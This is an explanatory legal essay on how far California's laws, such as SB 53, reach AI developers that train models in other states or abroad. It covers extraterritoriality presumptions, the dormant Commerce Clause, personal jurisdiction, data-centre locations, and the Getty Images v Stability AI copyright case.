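# California's legal reach over AI developers that train and operate outside the state

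## Where an AI developer is located, and the tests a state rule must pass

Many of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models are based in California. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the state's legislature, governor and Attorney General have become some of the industry's most important rule-makers. But the companies train their largest models mostly in other states, some do research through subsidiaries abroad, and they sell almost everywhere. How far California's rules apply to these activities depends on older areas of American law that determine how courts read the geographic reach of a state's statutes, what the federal Constitution lets a state regulate, and when a court has power over a company. Judges have applied very little of this law to AI so far.

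The chief executive and senior staff of an imaginary AI developer work in San Francisco. The company is a Delaware corporation, which means it filed its founding papers there, though it might do nothing else there. It trains its models on a cluster of specialised chips in Texas. Some of its researchers work in London for a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. Its users live all over the world, including several million in California.

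There are five correct answers to where this developer is located, and a legal rule can depend on any of them. It is incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs its internal affairs, such as a shareholder's complaint about the board. Its leaders work in San Francisco, its chips are in Texas, and its London researchers have a British employer and a British office. A consumer protection official would also locate it wherever a customer opens its app.

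### Training, internal use and deployment

Training is the computation that produces a model or further modifies it. The chips that perform it are in Texas, but the engineers who choose the data, start the run and monitor its progress may work remotely from San Francisco or London. So the location of training could mean either where the machines are or where the people directing them are.

Internal use begins when the developer's own staff start using a model, for instance to write code or run experiments, or start testing it for dangerous abilities. This can happen well before release, and some models are never released. In June 2025 a working group set up by Governor Gavin Newsom published a report on AI policy. According to TIME (2025), the report called for more visibility into how companies test and use systems internally, because worrying behaviour might first appear there.

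Deployment makes the model available to people outside the company through an app, a connection to other firms' software, or a public download of the model itself. Answering users' requests also requires chips, which may be in yet another state.

A developer can train a model in Texas, let its London researchers use it for months and then sell access to it in Fresno. A court would look at a different place depending on whether a state rule covered training, internal use or release.

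Any such rule must pass three tests, and it can pass one while failing another. The rule's text must cover the developer's conduct. The federal Constitution must allow the state to regulate that conduct. The state must also be able to enforce the rule against the developer, which depends on the power of courts and on what the state can get hold of.

### Does the rule cover the conduct?

Coverage starts with the trigger, the fact that makes a rule apply to someone. Four kinds matter here.

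Residence is one basis for a state's legal reach. For example, a state can tax its residents' income wherever they earn it. For a company, the nearest thing to residence is its headquarters or state of incorporation, though a statute's reach can also depend on the residence of the person it protects.

Other rules depend on where the act takes place. A state's speed limit applies to everyone who drives on its roads, wherever they live, but not to driving in the next state. If a training rule worked this way, the developer would argue that the training took place in Texas, and the state would probably answer that people in San Francisco had ordered and supervised it.

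A rule can also depend on whether a model is sold or made available to users in the state. Such a rule applies equally to sellers in Tokyo and San Francisco, but it does not apply while a model is kept inside the company. State AI laws generally take this form, according to the 2026 Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, which describes them as applying to firms that serve a state's residents, wherever the firms are headquartered.

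Doing business in the state is the broadest and vaguest trigger. Offices, employees, contracts and sales may all count, and statutes differ on how much is enough.

Legislatures can combine these or name no place at all, as California's did in SB 53, its 2025 transparency law for developers of the largest models. When a statute leaves the matter open, California courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, which assumes that the statute does not govern conduct outside the state. Plaintiff Magazine's *Golden State boundaries* (2024) explains that the presumption is overcome if the legislature unequivocally states a wider intent, or if a court can reasonably infer one from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history. A court can therefore find a wider reach in a statute that never mentions other states.

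This is California's own rule, separate from the similar presumption that federal courts apply to Acts of Congress. In *Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality in State Law* (2020), law professor William Dodge surveyed all fifty states and found that twenty apply such a presumption to their own statutes and nearly as many have rejected one. The versions differ in ways that can decide a case. Federal courts first look for a clear sign that Congress meant a statute to apply abroad. If they find none, they still apply the statute if the conduct it focuses on took place in the United States. A state's version may lack this second step, as the Transnational Litigation Blog points out in *State Presumptions Against Extraterritoriality Apply to State Statutes*.

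For the hypothetical developer, much depends on which conduct a statute regulates. If it regulates the decision to train a model, and executives made that decision in San Francisco, a court could treat the case as an ordinary application of California law inside California. If it regulates the computation, the court would be dealing with conduct in Texas.

A statute that covers the conduct may still have to yield to another law. Buxbaum (2017), a law professor at Indiana University, distinguishes a law's scope, or whether it applies at all, from its priority over other laws that could also apply. Courts settle priority with choice-of-law rules, which in an injury case often favour the law of the place where the injury occurred. Dodge thinks these rules work well enough that states don't need a presumption against extraterritoriality. California has one anyway. Its legislature can overcome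 the presumption by writing more clearly, but it cannot change the limits in the federal Constitution.

### May the state regulate it?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this power a restriction on the states, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Restraint on State Powers* describes this restriction as the "negative" side of the clause, and lawyers call it the dormant Commerce Clause.

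*The Dormant Commerce Clause and Geolocation*, a 2022 draft by Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh from The Volokh Conspiracy, describes two main tests for a state rule. First, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce, which usually means it may not favour its own firms over outsiders. Second, even a law that treats everyone alike fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A California rule that applied only to out-of-state developers would immediately raise a problem under the first test. A rule for all developers would have to pass the second, whose outcome is much harder to predict.

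The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this weighing has shifted in the states' favour, because online companies can now tell where a user is and adjust the product state by state. That argument is persuasive for a rule about what Californian users see, but less so for a rule about training, since a single training run produces the model that users in every state will get.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the dormant Commerce Clause contains a further test that forbids any state law whose practical effect is to control conduct elsewhere. Supreme Court opinions from the 1980s on alcohol prices contain language that broad. Goldsmith and Volokh, writing before the Court returned to the question in 2023, argue that courts cannot take this language literally because ordinary state laws change conduct in other states all the time. A national retailer, for example, already has to fit its checkout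 data collection to each state's privacy law, and many firms find it easiest to adopt the strictest state's rule everywhere. *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) takes the stricter view that the Constitution does ban extraterritorial state laws, even if the sources of the ban are scattered across several clauses.

A state rule must also satisfy due process, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of fair legal treatment. Together with the clause that makes states respect one another's laws, due process lets a state regulate outside conduct only if that conduct has a "significant contact" with the state, or several contacts that are significant when combined. California would presumably point to the developer's headquarters and to any staff there who directed the Texas training run.

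These constitutional questions are now also a matter of federal policy. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced a task force to do so. One of its grounds is the burden on interstate commerce. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that differences between state laws are not in themselves a constitutional injury, and that courts must judge each statute on evidence of its own burdens and benefits.

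### Can the state enforce it?

A court can order a company to do something only if it has personal jurisdiction, the power to bind that particular defendant. Personal jurisdiction can be general, which covers any claim against the company wherever it arose, or specific, which covers only claims that arise from or relate to the company's dealings with the state.

The leading decision on general jurisdiction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014). Twenty-two residents of Argentina sued the German carmaker Daimler in a California federal court, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped state security forces kidnap, torture and kill workers during the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983. Nothing in the complaint had happened in California. The plaintiffs relied on the California presence of a different subsidiary, Mercedes-Benz USA. It had several facilities in the state,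 including a regional office, and its sales there made up 2.4% of Daimler's worldwide sales. The Court held that this was not enough. A court may hear any and all claims against a company only where the company is "at home", and the standard examples are its place of incorporation and its principal place of business.

The justices illustrated the point with two car accidents. A Californian injured in California by a defective Mercedes can rely on specific jurisdiction if Daimler has deliberately served that market. Polish passengers whose car overturns in Poland could sue in California only if its courts had general jurisdiction over Daimler, which they do not. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, every state with sizable Mercedes sales could hear every claim against Daimler. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning. She thought that general jurisdiction should depend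 on a company's ties to the state, however much business it did elsewhere, and complained that the majority had found Daimler "too big for general jurisdiction".

A company's principal place of business can be hard to identify when its managers and its operations are in different states. The car rental company Hertz had 273 of its 1,606 locations in California and took in about $811 million of its $4.371 billion annual revenue there, more than in any other state, so lower courts concluded that California was its principal place of business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that the principal place of business is the "nerve center", where senior officers direct, control and coordinate the company. This is normally the headquarters, but if the supposed headquarters is only a mail drop or a bare office with a computer, courts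 must look for the place from which people actually run the company. The Court acknowledged that the test would be hard to apply when officers work from several cities and confer over the internet.

*Hertz* interpreted a federal statute about which lawsuits belong in federal court, and *Daimler* cited it only for the value of simple rules. Reading the two together is still natural, and it fits what courts do. *Daimler* left room for a company to be at home elsewhere as well in an exceptional case, but *Ditching Daimler and Nixing the Nexus* (2023), an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, reports that in practice courts have recognised only headquarters and place of incorporation. A state can sometimes extend its courts' jurisdiction by statute. Pennsylvania's law lets its courts hear any claim against a company that has registered to do business there, and the U.S. Supreme Court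 allowed this in 2023.

California and Delaware courts can therefore hear any claim against the imaginary developer. The Texas cluster, however large, probably does not make Texas a home, because the nerve-center test does not depend on where a company keeps its equipment. The London subsidiary needs its own analysis because it is a separate company. The Congressional Research Service's *Due Process Limits on the Jurisdiction of Courts* (2017) notes that personal jurisdiction is a familiar obstacle for people suing foreign firms in American courts.

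A headquarters in San Francisco also puts the developer's bank accounts, offices and executives within the state's reach. A court there can usually order the developer to hand over records it controls, even if the servers that hold them are elsewhere. But California's officers have no authority to enter a building in Texas that houses the chips it uses.

All of this concerns which court can hear a claim, not which law the court should apply. Suppose a Texan who lives beside the cluster cannot sleep because of the noise from its cooling fans and sues the developer in San Francisco. The court has power over the company because the company is at home there. It would still have to decide whether a California noise statute covers a building in Texas, and whether the Constitution would let California set the permitted noise level there. The location of the headquarters might count in both decisions,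 as a sign that relevant conduct took place in California or as one of the contacts that due process requires, but it would not settle either.

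## Where frontier models are trained

Real developers are spread out much like the imaginary one. At the end of November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI was tracking 99 large AI data centers worldwide, using satellite images, permits and company statements. The five largest are in Tennessee, Indiana, Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Companies headquartered in California use at least four of these five to build or run frontier models, the industry's name for the most capable models of the day.

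Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the electricity their computing hardware can draw when all of it is running. Each of the three largest sites can draw more than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts (MW) according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The table below uses Epoch's November estimates. The figure for Google comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which republishes Epoch's data with the owner and user of each site.

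| Developer | Headquarters | Largest site in operation | IT power | Owner of the chips | Largest expansion or new site under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | Stargate New Mexico, 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | New Carlisle, 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Google | Mountain View | Pryor, Oklahoma | 368 MW | Google | None among Epoch's five largest |
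| Meta | Menlo Park | Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana, 1,632 MW in 2028 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Palo Alto | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, 1,531 MW in 2027 |

Epoch says that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly have anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. The projections are even less certain because building schedules change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, but Epoch now expects that site to become the largest in 2028, at 2,263 MW. OpenAI will probably be one of its users. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Epoch calculates that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

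The same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer users' requests, and an owner can divide a site among several customers, so a site's size doesn't show what the developer does there. The evidence of training is best for New Carlisle. OODAloop's *Amazon opens $11 billion AI data center in rural Indiana* reports that Amazon built the site exclusively to train and run Anthropic's models. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Cursor, a coding company, carried out one stage of training for its Composer model at Colossus 2. For Abilene and Prometheus, Epoch identifies the user but not how that user divides the chips between training and serving users. Epoch labels Google DeepMind's use of the Pryor site as speculative.

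None of the five developers is incorporated in California. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were all Delaware corporations. xAI was a Nevada corporation and has since become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which is incorporated and headquartered in Texas. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies* still lists Palo Alto as SpaceXAI's headquarters. A court applying the nerve-center test might have to determine whether officers in Palo Alto or in Texas actually direct the AI business.

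Some of the research happens abroad. Google does much of its AI research through Google DeepMind in London, Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ researchers in London.

### California's share

In Epoch's summary, the American states with the most sites on its list are Texas with 15, Ohio and Virginia with 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa with 4 each. California isn't among them, so it presumably has no more than four. The nine largest sites on AIAIAI.FYI's mid-November copy of the list are all outside California, and the ninth has 368 MW. Four California sites of that size would total about 1.5 gigawatts (GW), or 9% of the list's 15.7 GW. California's true share is probably much lower, since four sites of average size among those below the top nine would make up 3 or 4%.

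A study reported by Broadband Breakfast counts differently and finds eight AI data centers in California, more than in any state except Texas. But they contain only about 216,000 chips, compared with more than 1.27 million in Tennessee and roughly 500,000 in Ohio. California, Tennessee, Ohio and Virginia together have about 2.15 million, so once Texas and the remaining states are included, California's share of the national total must be below 10% on this count too.

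Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The list generally excludes facilities that opened before 2024, and Epoch has trouble finding those under 100 MW. California has many older and smaller data centers. The tracking website Data Center Map lists 296 data centers of all kinds there, including some still in development, according to Gilroy Dispatch's *More than 100 data centers dot Silicon Valley landscape*. Only Virginia and Texas have more, and the city of Santa Clara alone has 69. So California may well have a larger share of all AI computing than of the giant sites.

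Smaller sites matter because a developer can train a model covered by California's law without a giant one. SB 53 applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts that site's capacity at the equivalent of 1,019,000 H100s. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip that can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At full speed, Abilene would reach 10^26 operations in about 14 hours. Training runs operate well below full speed, but even at a third of it, the site would need less than two days.

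A much smaller cluster could also pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, had about 25,000 H100-equivalents and 35 MW when it started up in August 2024. At a third of full speed, a cluster of that size would take about ten weeks to pass the threshold. Epoch looks for American sites that will eventually have roughly 100 MW, so a California building could be large enough for such a training run but too small for Epoch's list.

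### Why the sites are elsewhere

Chatbot users notice slow answers, which is a reason to keep some chips near them. No users are waiting for a response during training, so a developer can train a model wherever there is enough electricity. Developers of large training centers look first for available power and large tracts of land, according to Energy Central's summary of a 2026 study by the electricity research institute EPRI.

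Bloom Energy expects California to lose ground because of tighter power supplies, complicated permitting and longer waits for a grid connection, according to Semafor's *US data center load set to double by 2028, report finds* (2026). It expects Texas to have more than 40 GW of data center capacity by 2028, nearly 30% of the national total. Bloom sells equipment for generating power on site, so it has a commercial interest in describing the grid as strained. But the property firm JLL also thinks that markets with fast power connections are pulling ahead of slower and more expensive ones, as Hoodline (2026) reports. Current plans support this view. The Energy Mag's *Mapping Out America's AI Data Center Boom* (2026) counts 336 planned data centers in Texas and 21 in California.

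Sites outside California can be much larger than those within it. Hoodline describes a 159-acre plot in San Jose as one of the last big sites available there. New Carlisle occupies 1,200 acres, and the Abilene development occupies 1,000. Lockwood says the Abilene site was chosen because it is near surplus wind power.

The price of land probably matters less than the wait for power. Epoch assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to the building, utility works and land combined. Cheaper land in Texas would reduce that total only slightly, but waiting two more years for a grid connection would put a developer two years behind its competitors.

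California's share will rise if much of the new power planned for San Jose goes to AI chips. The city's mayor announced an agreement in 2025 under which the utility PG&E would upgrade its network to supply the city with more than 2,000 MW, and Microsoft broke ground on a data center there in June 2026.

### Training one model in several places

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model begins as billions of random numbers, called weights. It predicts what comes next in a text, and after each batch of text the software adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. Thousands of chips split each batch and must combine their adjustments before starting the next, so it helps to have all the chips in one place.

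Developers can train a single model at several sites if the connections between them are fast enough, or if the sites combine their updates to the model less often. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had linked its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin so they could work on the same training job.

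Pre-training produces a set of files containing the weights. The developer can copy these files to another state and continue training there.

A later stage, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt many tasks, such as fixing faults in software. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Many of the chips only produce attempts. They need updated weights from time to time but don't have to be next to the chips that make the updates, so this stage is easier to spread across locations than pre-training. Cursor's work at Colossus 2 was reinforcement learning, and its offices are in San Francisco, about 2,000 miles from Memphis.

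The engineers who direct both stages remotely can return to an earlier saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. Data center staff replace broken parts and keep the cooling running, and they may not know which model is on the machines.

Suppose the imaginary developer pre-trains a model for three months in Texas and Ohio, then spends a month on reinforcement learning in Indiana. Its engineers in San Francisco direct all of the work, with help from London. A lawyer could argue that the training took place in Texas and Ohio, where the machines performed most of the computation. Another could argue for Indiana, where the weights reached the form the company sells. A third could argue for San Francisco, because people there decided what to train and how. A statute that refers simply to training "in this state" does not settle the question, and a court might decide that training took place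 in all four states.

The developer also has some control over where a model is trained. If a state strictly regulated reinforcement learning on its territory, the developer could copy the weights elsewhere before that stage began. Moving the several hundred people who direct the work would be much harder.

### What the host states control

State and local authorities in Tennessee, not California's agencies, decide whether a data center there may burn gas or draw water. Epoch says that builders typically need air, water and building permits. Nearly every large site needs an air permit because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run, and any site with gas turbines needs one too. The builder must also get a connection from the local utility or grid operator, unless it generates all its own power.

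xAI built its Memphis sites quickly, partly by bringing in gas turbines. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, which includes Memphis, issued an air permit for turbines at Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, appealed against it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists both the permit and the appeal among its sources. For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. If that was the reason, a border a few miles away allowed xAI to pick its regulator without moving its chips.

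Host states can also act after a site opens. Under a Texas law from 2025, Senate Bill 6, large new electricity users must have equipment that lets the grid operator or utility cut their supply in an emergency. The law exists to protect the grid, and it applies to a steelworks as much as to a data center. Still, it gives Texas a physical means of stopping a training run on its territory, which California lacks. (The proposed power to order an emergency shutdown, a later subject, would have to work around this.)

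Local opposition may increase the use of these powers. AIAIAI.FYI lists eight contested, blocked or abandoned data center projects, and it cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area.

Permits of this kind are badly suited to regulating AI itself. An air permit can limit how long a turbine runs, but it does not govern what data a developer uses or how the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities. A host state could pass its own law on those subjects. It would face the same constitutional limits as California but would have the advantage that the computation takes place on its territory.

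### When the developer rents the cluster

OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two developers in the table with headquarters in San Francisco, are also the two that depend most on other companies' chips. At Abilene, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe built the data center, and Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, will own the hardware at the Ohio and Milam County, Texas, sites of OpenAI's Stargate project, and Oracle will own it at the project's other American sites.

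Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon and from a competitor. In May 2026 it agreed to take all 340 MW of capacity at the competitor's Colossus 1 data center, and it also uses part of Colossus 2.

When a developer rents its training cluster, a rule may cover only the owner or only the tenant. A statute that placed duties on the cluster's owner would bind Oracle and Amazon but not OpenAI or Anthropic, even though the tenants choose what to train. A statute that applied to whoever starts a training run would cover the tenants wherever the chips were and whoever owned them. The owner might still have other duties, for example under its air permit, and could pass the cost or restrictions on to the tenant through the lease.

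Enforcement also depends on who owns the chips. A California court has general jurisdiction over OpenAI and can order it to stop using the chips at Abilene. It would have a harder time ordering Oracle to act, because Oracle is headquartered and incorporated outside California. The state would have to rely on specific jurisdiction, and Oracle's contract with OpenAI, a San Francisco company, might or might not be enough to establish it. SpaceXAI, which owns the Memphis chips, could be easier to reach, because it would be subject to general jurisdiction in California if its headquarters are in fact in Palo Alto.

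Records are a smaller obstacle because the tenant normally controls the code, training logs and test results. But the cluster's owner knows how much power and which machines the tenant uses, and a court may need the owner's records to check how much computation the tenant used.

A tenant can also move more easily than an owner. One of the agreements at Colossus allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice, according to Measured AI. A developer with such a lease could finish one training run in Tennessee and begin the next in Ohio without selling any buildings or chips. A tenant can also become the owner's subsidiary. Cursor became a tenant at Colossus 2 in April 2026, and two months later SpaceX announced that it would buy the company for $60 billion in shares. Any rule that treats a tenant differently from the owner's subsidiary would have to account for such a change, even if the same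 people kept using the same chips.

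## Getty Images v Stability AI: a law tied to the place of training

An English copyright case came close to deciding how a law tied to the place of training applies to a local company that trains abroad. The defendant, Stability AI, is registered in England, has staff in London, and is best known for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The model was released publicly in August 2022 and was trained on Amazon's chips outside the United Kingdom. The main claimant was Getty Images, a Seattle picture agency that licenses photographs and video in more than 200 countries.

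Getty sued Stability in London in January 2023, alleging that it had taken millions of Getty's photographs from Getty's websites without permission and used them to train Stable Diffusion. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* puts the number at 12 million. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some of Getty's pictures, so the case looked likely to decide whether a developer in the UK needs a licence to train on copyrighted work.

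But Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that a claimant under British copyright law must show that the infringing acts occurred in the UK. Registering a company in England does not bring its copying in other countries under English law. Getty therefore had to prove that someone had copied its photographs in the UK.

### Where the copying took place

Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION, a German non-profit organisation. Its largest dataset contains 5.85 billion entries, each pairing the web address of an image with a caption. It doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone who trains on it must first download them. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records Stability's account that the images were stored on the Amazon cluster and then, temporarily, in the memory of the training chips. Each step makes a copy wherever the machine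 is, so downloading photographs to a laptop in London might have given Getty a claim even if every training chip was in the United States.

The people involved, like those at the imaginary developer, worked in several places. Researchers from a university group in Munich trained the first versions of the model on Stability's cluster, which they accessed over the internet. One of them, Robin Rombach, joined Stability as head of research in the autumn of 2022 but stayed in Germany. Stability also had engineers in London, Los Angeles and Seattle.

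Getty had no direct evidence of copying in the UK when it sued. The law firm Freshfields notes that Getty inferred the place of training from the location of Stability's employees. Another firm, Reed Smith, says that only one paragraph of Getty's written case connected the training with any activity in the UK.

Stability asked the court to dismiss the training claim without a trial. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused on 1 December 2023, giving Getty a chance to find evidence for the claim. She said that if this had been the trial, Stability's evidence would strongly support a finding that no training or development had taken place in the UK. But she could end the claim early only if Getty had no real prospect of refuting that evidence later. The Global Legal Post's *High Court allows Getty Images’ IP dispute with Stability AI* reports that some of the material before her raised the possibility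 that developers had worked on the model from the UK, perhaps as contractors.

### Why Getty gave up the training claim

Getty didn't find enough evidence, and seven weeks before the trial it tried to add a 28-page statement about where and how Stability had developed the model. Bird & Bird, which represented Stability, reports that the judge considered this a very late amendment that would significantly harm Stability's ability to defend itself. According to Mondaq's account, both sides were at fault, because Stability had kept few records and its witnesses could say little about the earlier work, and Getty had not properly followed up new leads in the documents that Stability disclosed.

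At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all training and development had taken place on cloud servers outside the UK, and that nobody would have needed or wanted to download the training data to British computers. Mondaq describes this evidence as fairly convincing. Stability's search for relevant laptops in the UK was less convincing, and the employee who carried it out accepted under cross-examination that his method was flawed. The evidence about training hardly mattered by the time the judge wrote her decision, because Getty had abandoned the training claim shortly before closing arguments.

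The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) describes the use of computers abroad as the single fact that defeated the claim. That is a fair account of the outcome, although the court never ruled on where the training took place. Getty acknowledged that it had no evidence of training in the UK, Stability didn't ask for a formal declaration that training happened elsewhere, and the judge said she didn't need to make a finding. Her later order states that Getty withdrew the claim and that the court did not decide it. Another claimant with better records might still prove that some of the copying for a foreign training run took place in Britain.

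The judgment also shows how hard it can be to establish who performed the training. Stability had provided the Munich researchers with computing power for the first versions of the model. The judge held that this did not make Stability directly liable for any infringement. Even commissioning the work would not have done so. English law can sometimes hold two parties jointly liable for a wrong, but Getty had expressly declined to argue joint liability. A rule that covers only the person who carries out a training run could therefore miss a company that pays for the chips and lets someone else use them.

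### Importing a model trained abroad

Getty's second copyright argument did not depend on training in the UK. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also restricts trade in infringing copies made abroad. Otherwise, a factory could press pirated CDs in another country and ship them to British shops. A business infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an "infringing copy" and knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

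Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this test because making the weights had involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have been unlawful in the UK without a licence. It said that an infringing copy therefore entered the country when British users downloaded the weights. If the court had agreed, training abroad would have offered much less protection to a developer that wanted to distribute its model in Britain.

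In November 2025 the High Court accepted part of this argument but rejected the claim. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Copyright and AI* explains that an "article" need not be a physical object, so the word can cover an AI model. But a model must be a copy to be an infringing copy. Getty did not claim that the weights stored its pictures, and the judge found that they never had. Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* explains that using infringing copies to make something else does not make the new thing an infringing copy. For example, if someone illegally photocopied ten textbooks in Boston and used them to write a new one in her own words, a London bookshop could import the new book.

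Getty had slightly more success with its trade mark claim. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced images with a version of Getty's watermark, and the judge found some instances of infringement but could not say that they were widespread. Because this claim concerned images generated for users in the UK, British law applied even though Stability ran its image service on computers outside the country and its training of the model was beyond that law's reach.

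### The appeal

In December 2025, Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal against the decision on imported copies. She said the meaning of "infringing copy" was a pure question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", as quoted by Chambers, a legal directory. She refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark finding.

Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by 23 November, when Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still referred to "the current appeal". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the main issue is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The abandoned training claim is not part of the appeal.

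Even a victory for Getty might not affect most leading developers. Getty's theory of importation depends on users downloading the model, and both sides agreed that people who used Stable Diffusion through Stability's website or API did not download it. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their leading models only remotely, so on Getty's theory they would have imported nothing unless they also put a copy of the weights on a server in the UK.

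### What carries over to California

Even a local company can escape a rule that depends on where an act takes place by performing the act elsewhere. Stability may not have chosen its cluster with copyright in mind. It rented computing power from Amazon, and the location of the machines put the copying outside British law. Most of the largest training runs would already fall outside a California rule that applied only to computation performed in the state.

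This lesson applies only to rules tied to the place of training. Copyright covers copying, which happens on a machine. The English case does not prevent California from regulating an act that is harder to move, such as the decision to begin a training run.

A state would also find it easier than Getty did to prove where training took place, because it can require developers to keep records of where and when they train, and penalise them if they don't. Getty, as a private company, tried to reconstruct events inside Stability AI from the documents Stability disclosed. After the judgment, Getty complained that a lack of transparency rules made it difficult even for well-resourced companies to protect their work.

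In another respect, the comparison understates California's problem. When British copyright law doesn't cover an act of copying, another country's copyright law usually does. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where, according to Mondaq, most of the training took place, and it refiled that case in a federal court in San Francisco in August 2025. But a developer that moved a training run to Texas to avoid a California safety rule might face no comparable rule there.

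The UK Parliament could require a licence for every model offered to British users, wherever the developer trained it. A similar California law would have to satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional limit with no UK equivalent. An English judgment also does not bind a California court interpreting a California statute.

### The EU's alternative

The European Union has tried to close this gap for copyright. Its AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. EU law generally allows people to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, but copyright owners can opt out, for instance through a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must include a way to identify and respect these opt-outs. The duty to have a policy has applied since August 2025, with extra time for models that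 were already on the market.

Under Recital 106, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, any provider placing such a model on the EU market should comply with this duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere. The duty therefore applies when a provider places a model on the market, as some California rules do for goods such as pork, but it concerns what the developer did beforehand. If Stability had trained a new model in the United States while these rules were in force and offered it in France, training abroad would not have excused it from having a policy.

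Copyright lawyers have raised several objections, the simplest being that a recital does not have the legal force of an article. The EU's Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles but does not let them override or extend those articles. Article 53, which creates the duty, does not mention the place of training. A court could read the article in light of the recital, but it could also conclude that the recital describes a broader duty than the article creates.

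A more difficult objection is that the article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which, like Britain's, does not generally govern copying in other countries. A developer that copied a French newspaper's archive on a server in Ohio could argue that it had broken no EU copyright rule, so its policy did not need to cover that copying. Supporters of the recital can answer that the Act regulates products rather than copyright itself. On this view, respecting opt-outs is a condition of selling in Europe, much as a country might set conditions on how imported goods are made. That reading gives the recital a purpose, but no court has yet seriously tested it.

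Critics also object to the effect on other countries. American law may permit copying that a European opt-out forbids, and a developer normally trains one model for all its markets. To sell that model in Europe, the developer might have to follow European opt-outs even if it trains the model entirely in the United States. The EU answers that the developer can stay out of the European market, though this would be costly for a company with millions of European customers. A developer that uses a model only for its own research has not placed it on the market, so the copyright duty generally does not apply.

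## SB 53: a California law that names no place

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish their own safety plans, follow them, and tell the state about certain dangers. It does not set safety standards or require permission to train a model. None of its provisions depend on where the model is trained or where the developer or users are located. The law can apply while a model is still in training, months before the EU's copyright duty, which starts when a developer offers the model in Europe.

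The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) determine who must comply. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model. It is a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

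None of these definitions mentions California, and no other clause limits the act to companies based in the state, training done there or models that Californians use. The state's name appears in the legislature's findings, the names of agencies and codes, and a few provisions on matters such as reporting, but never as a condition for the act to apply.

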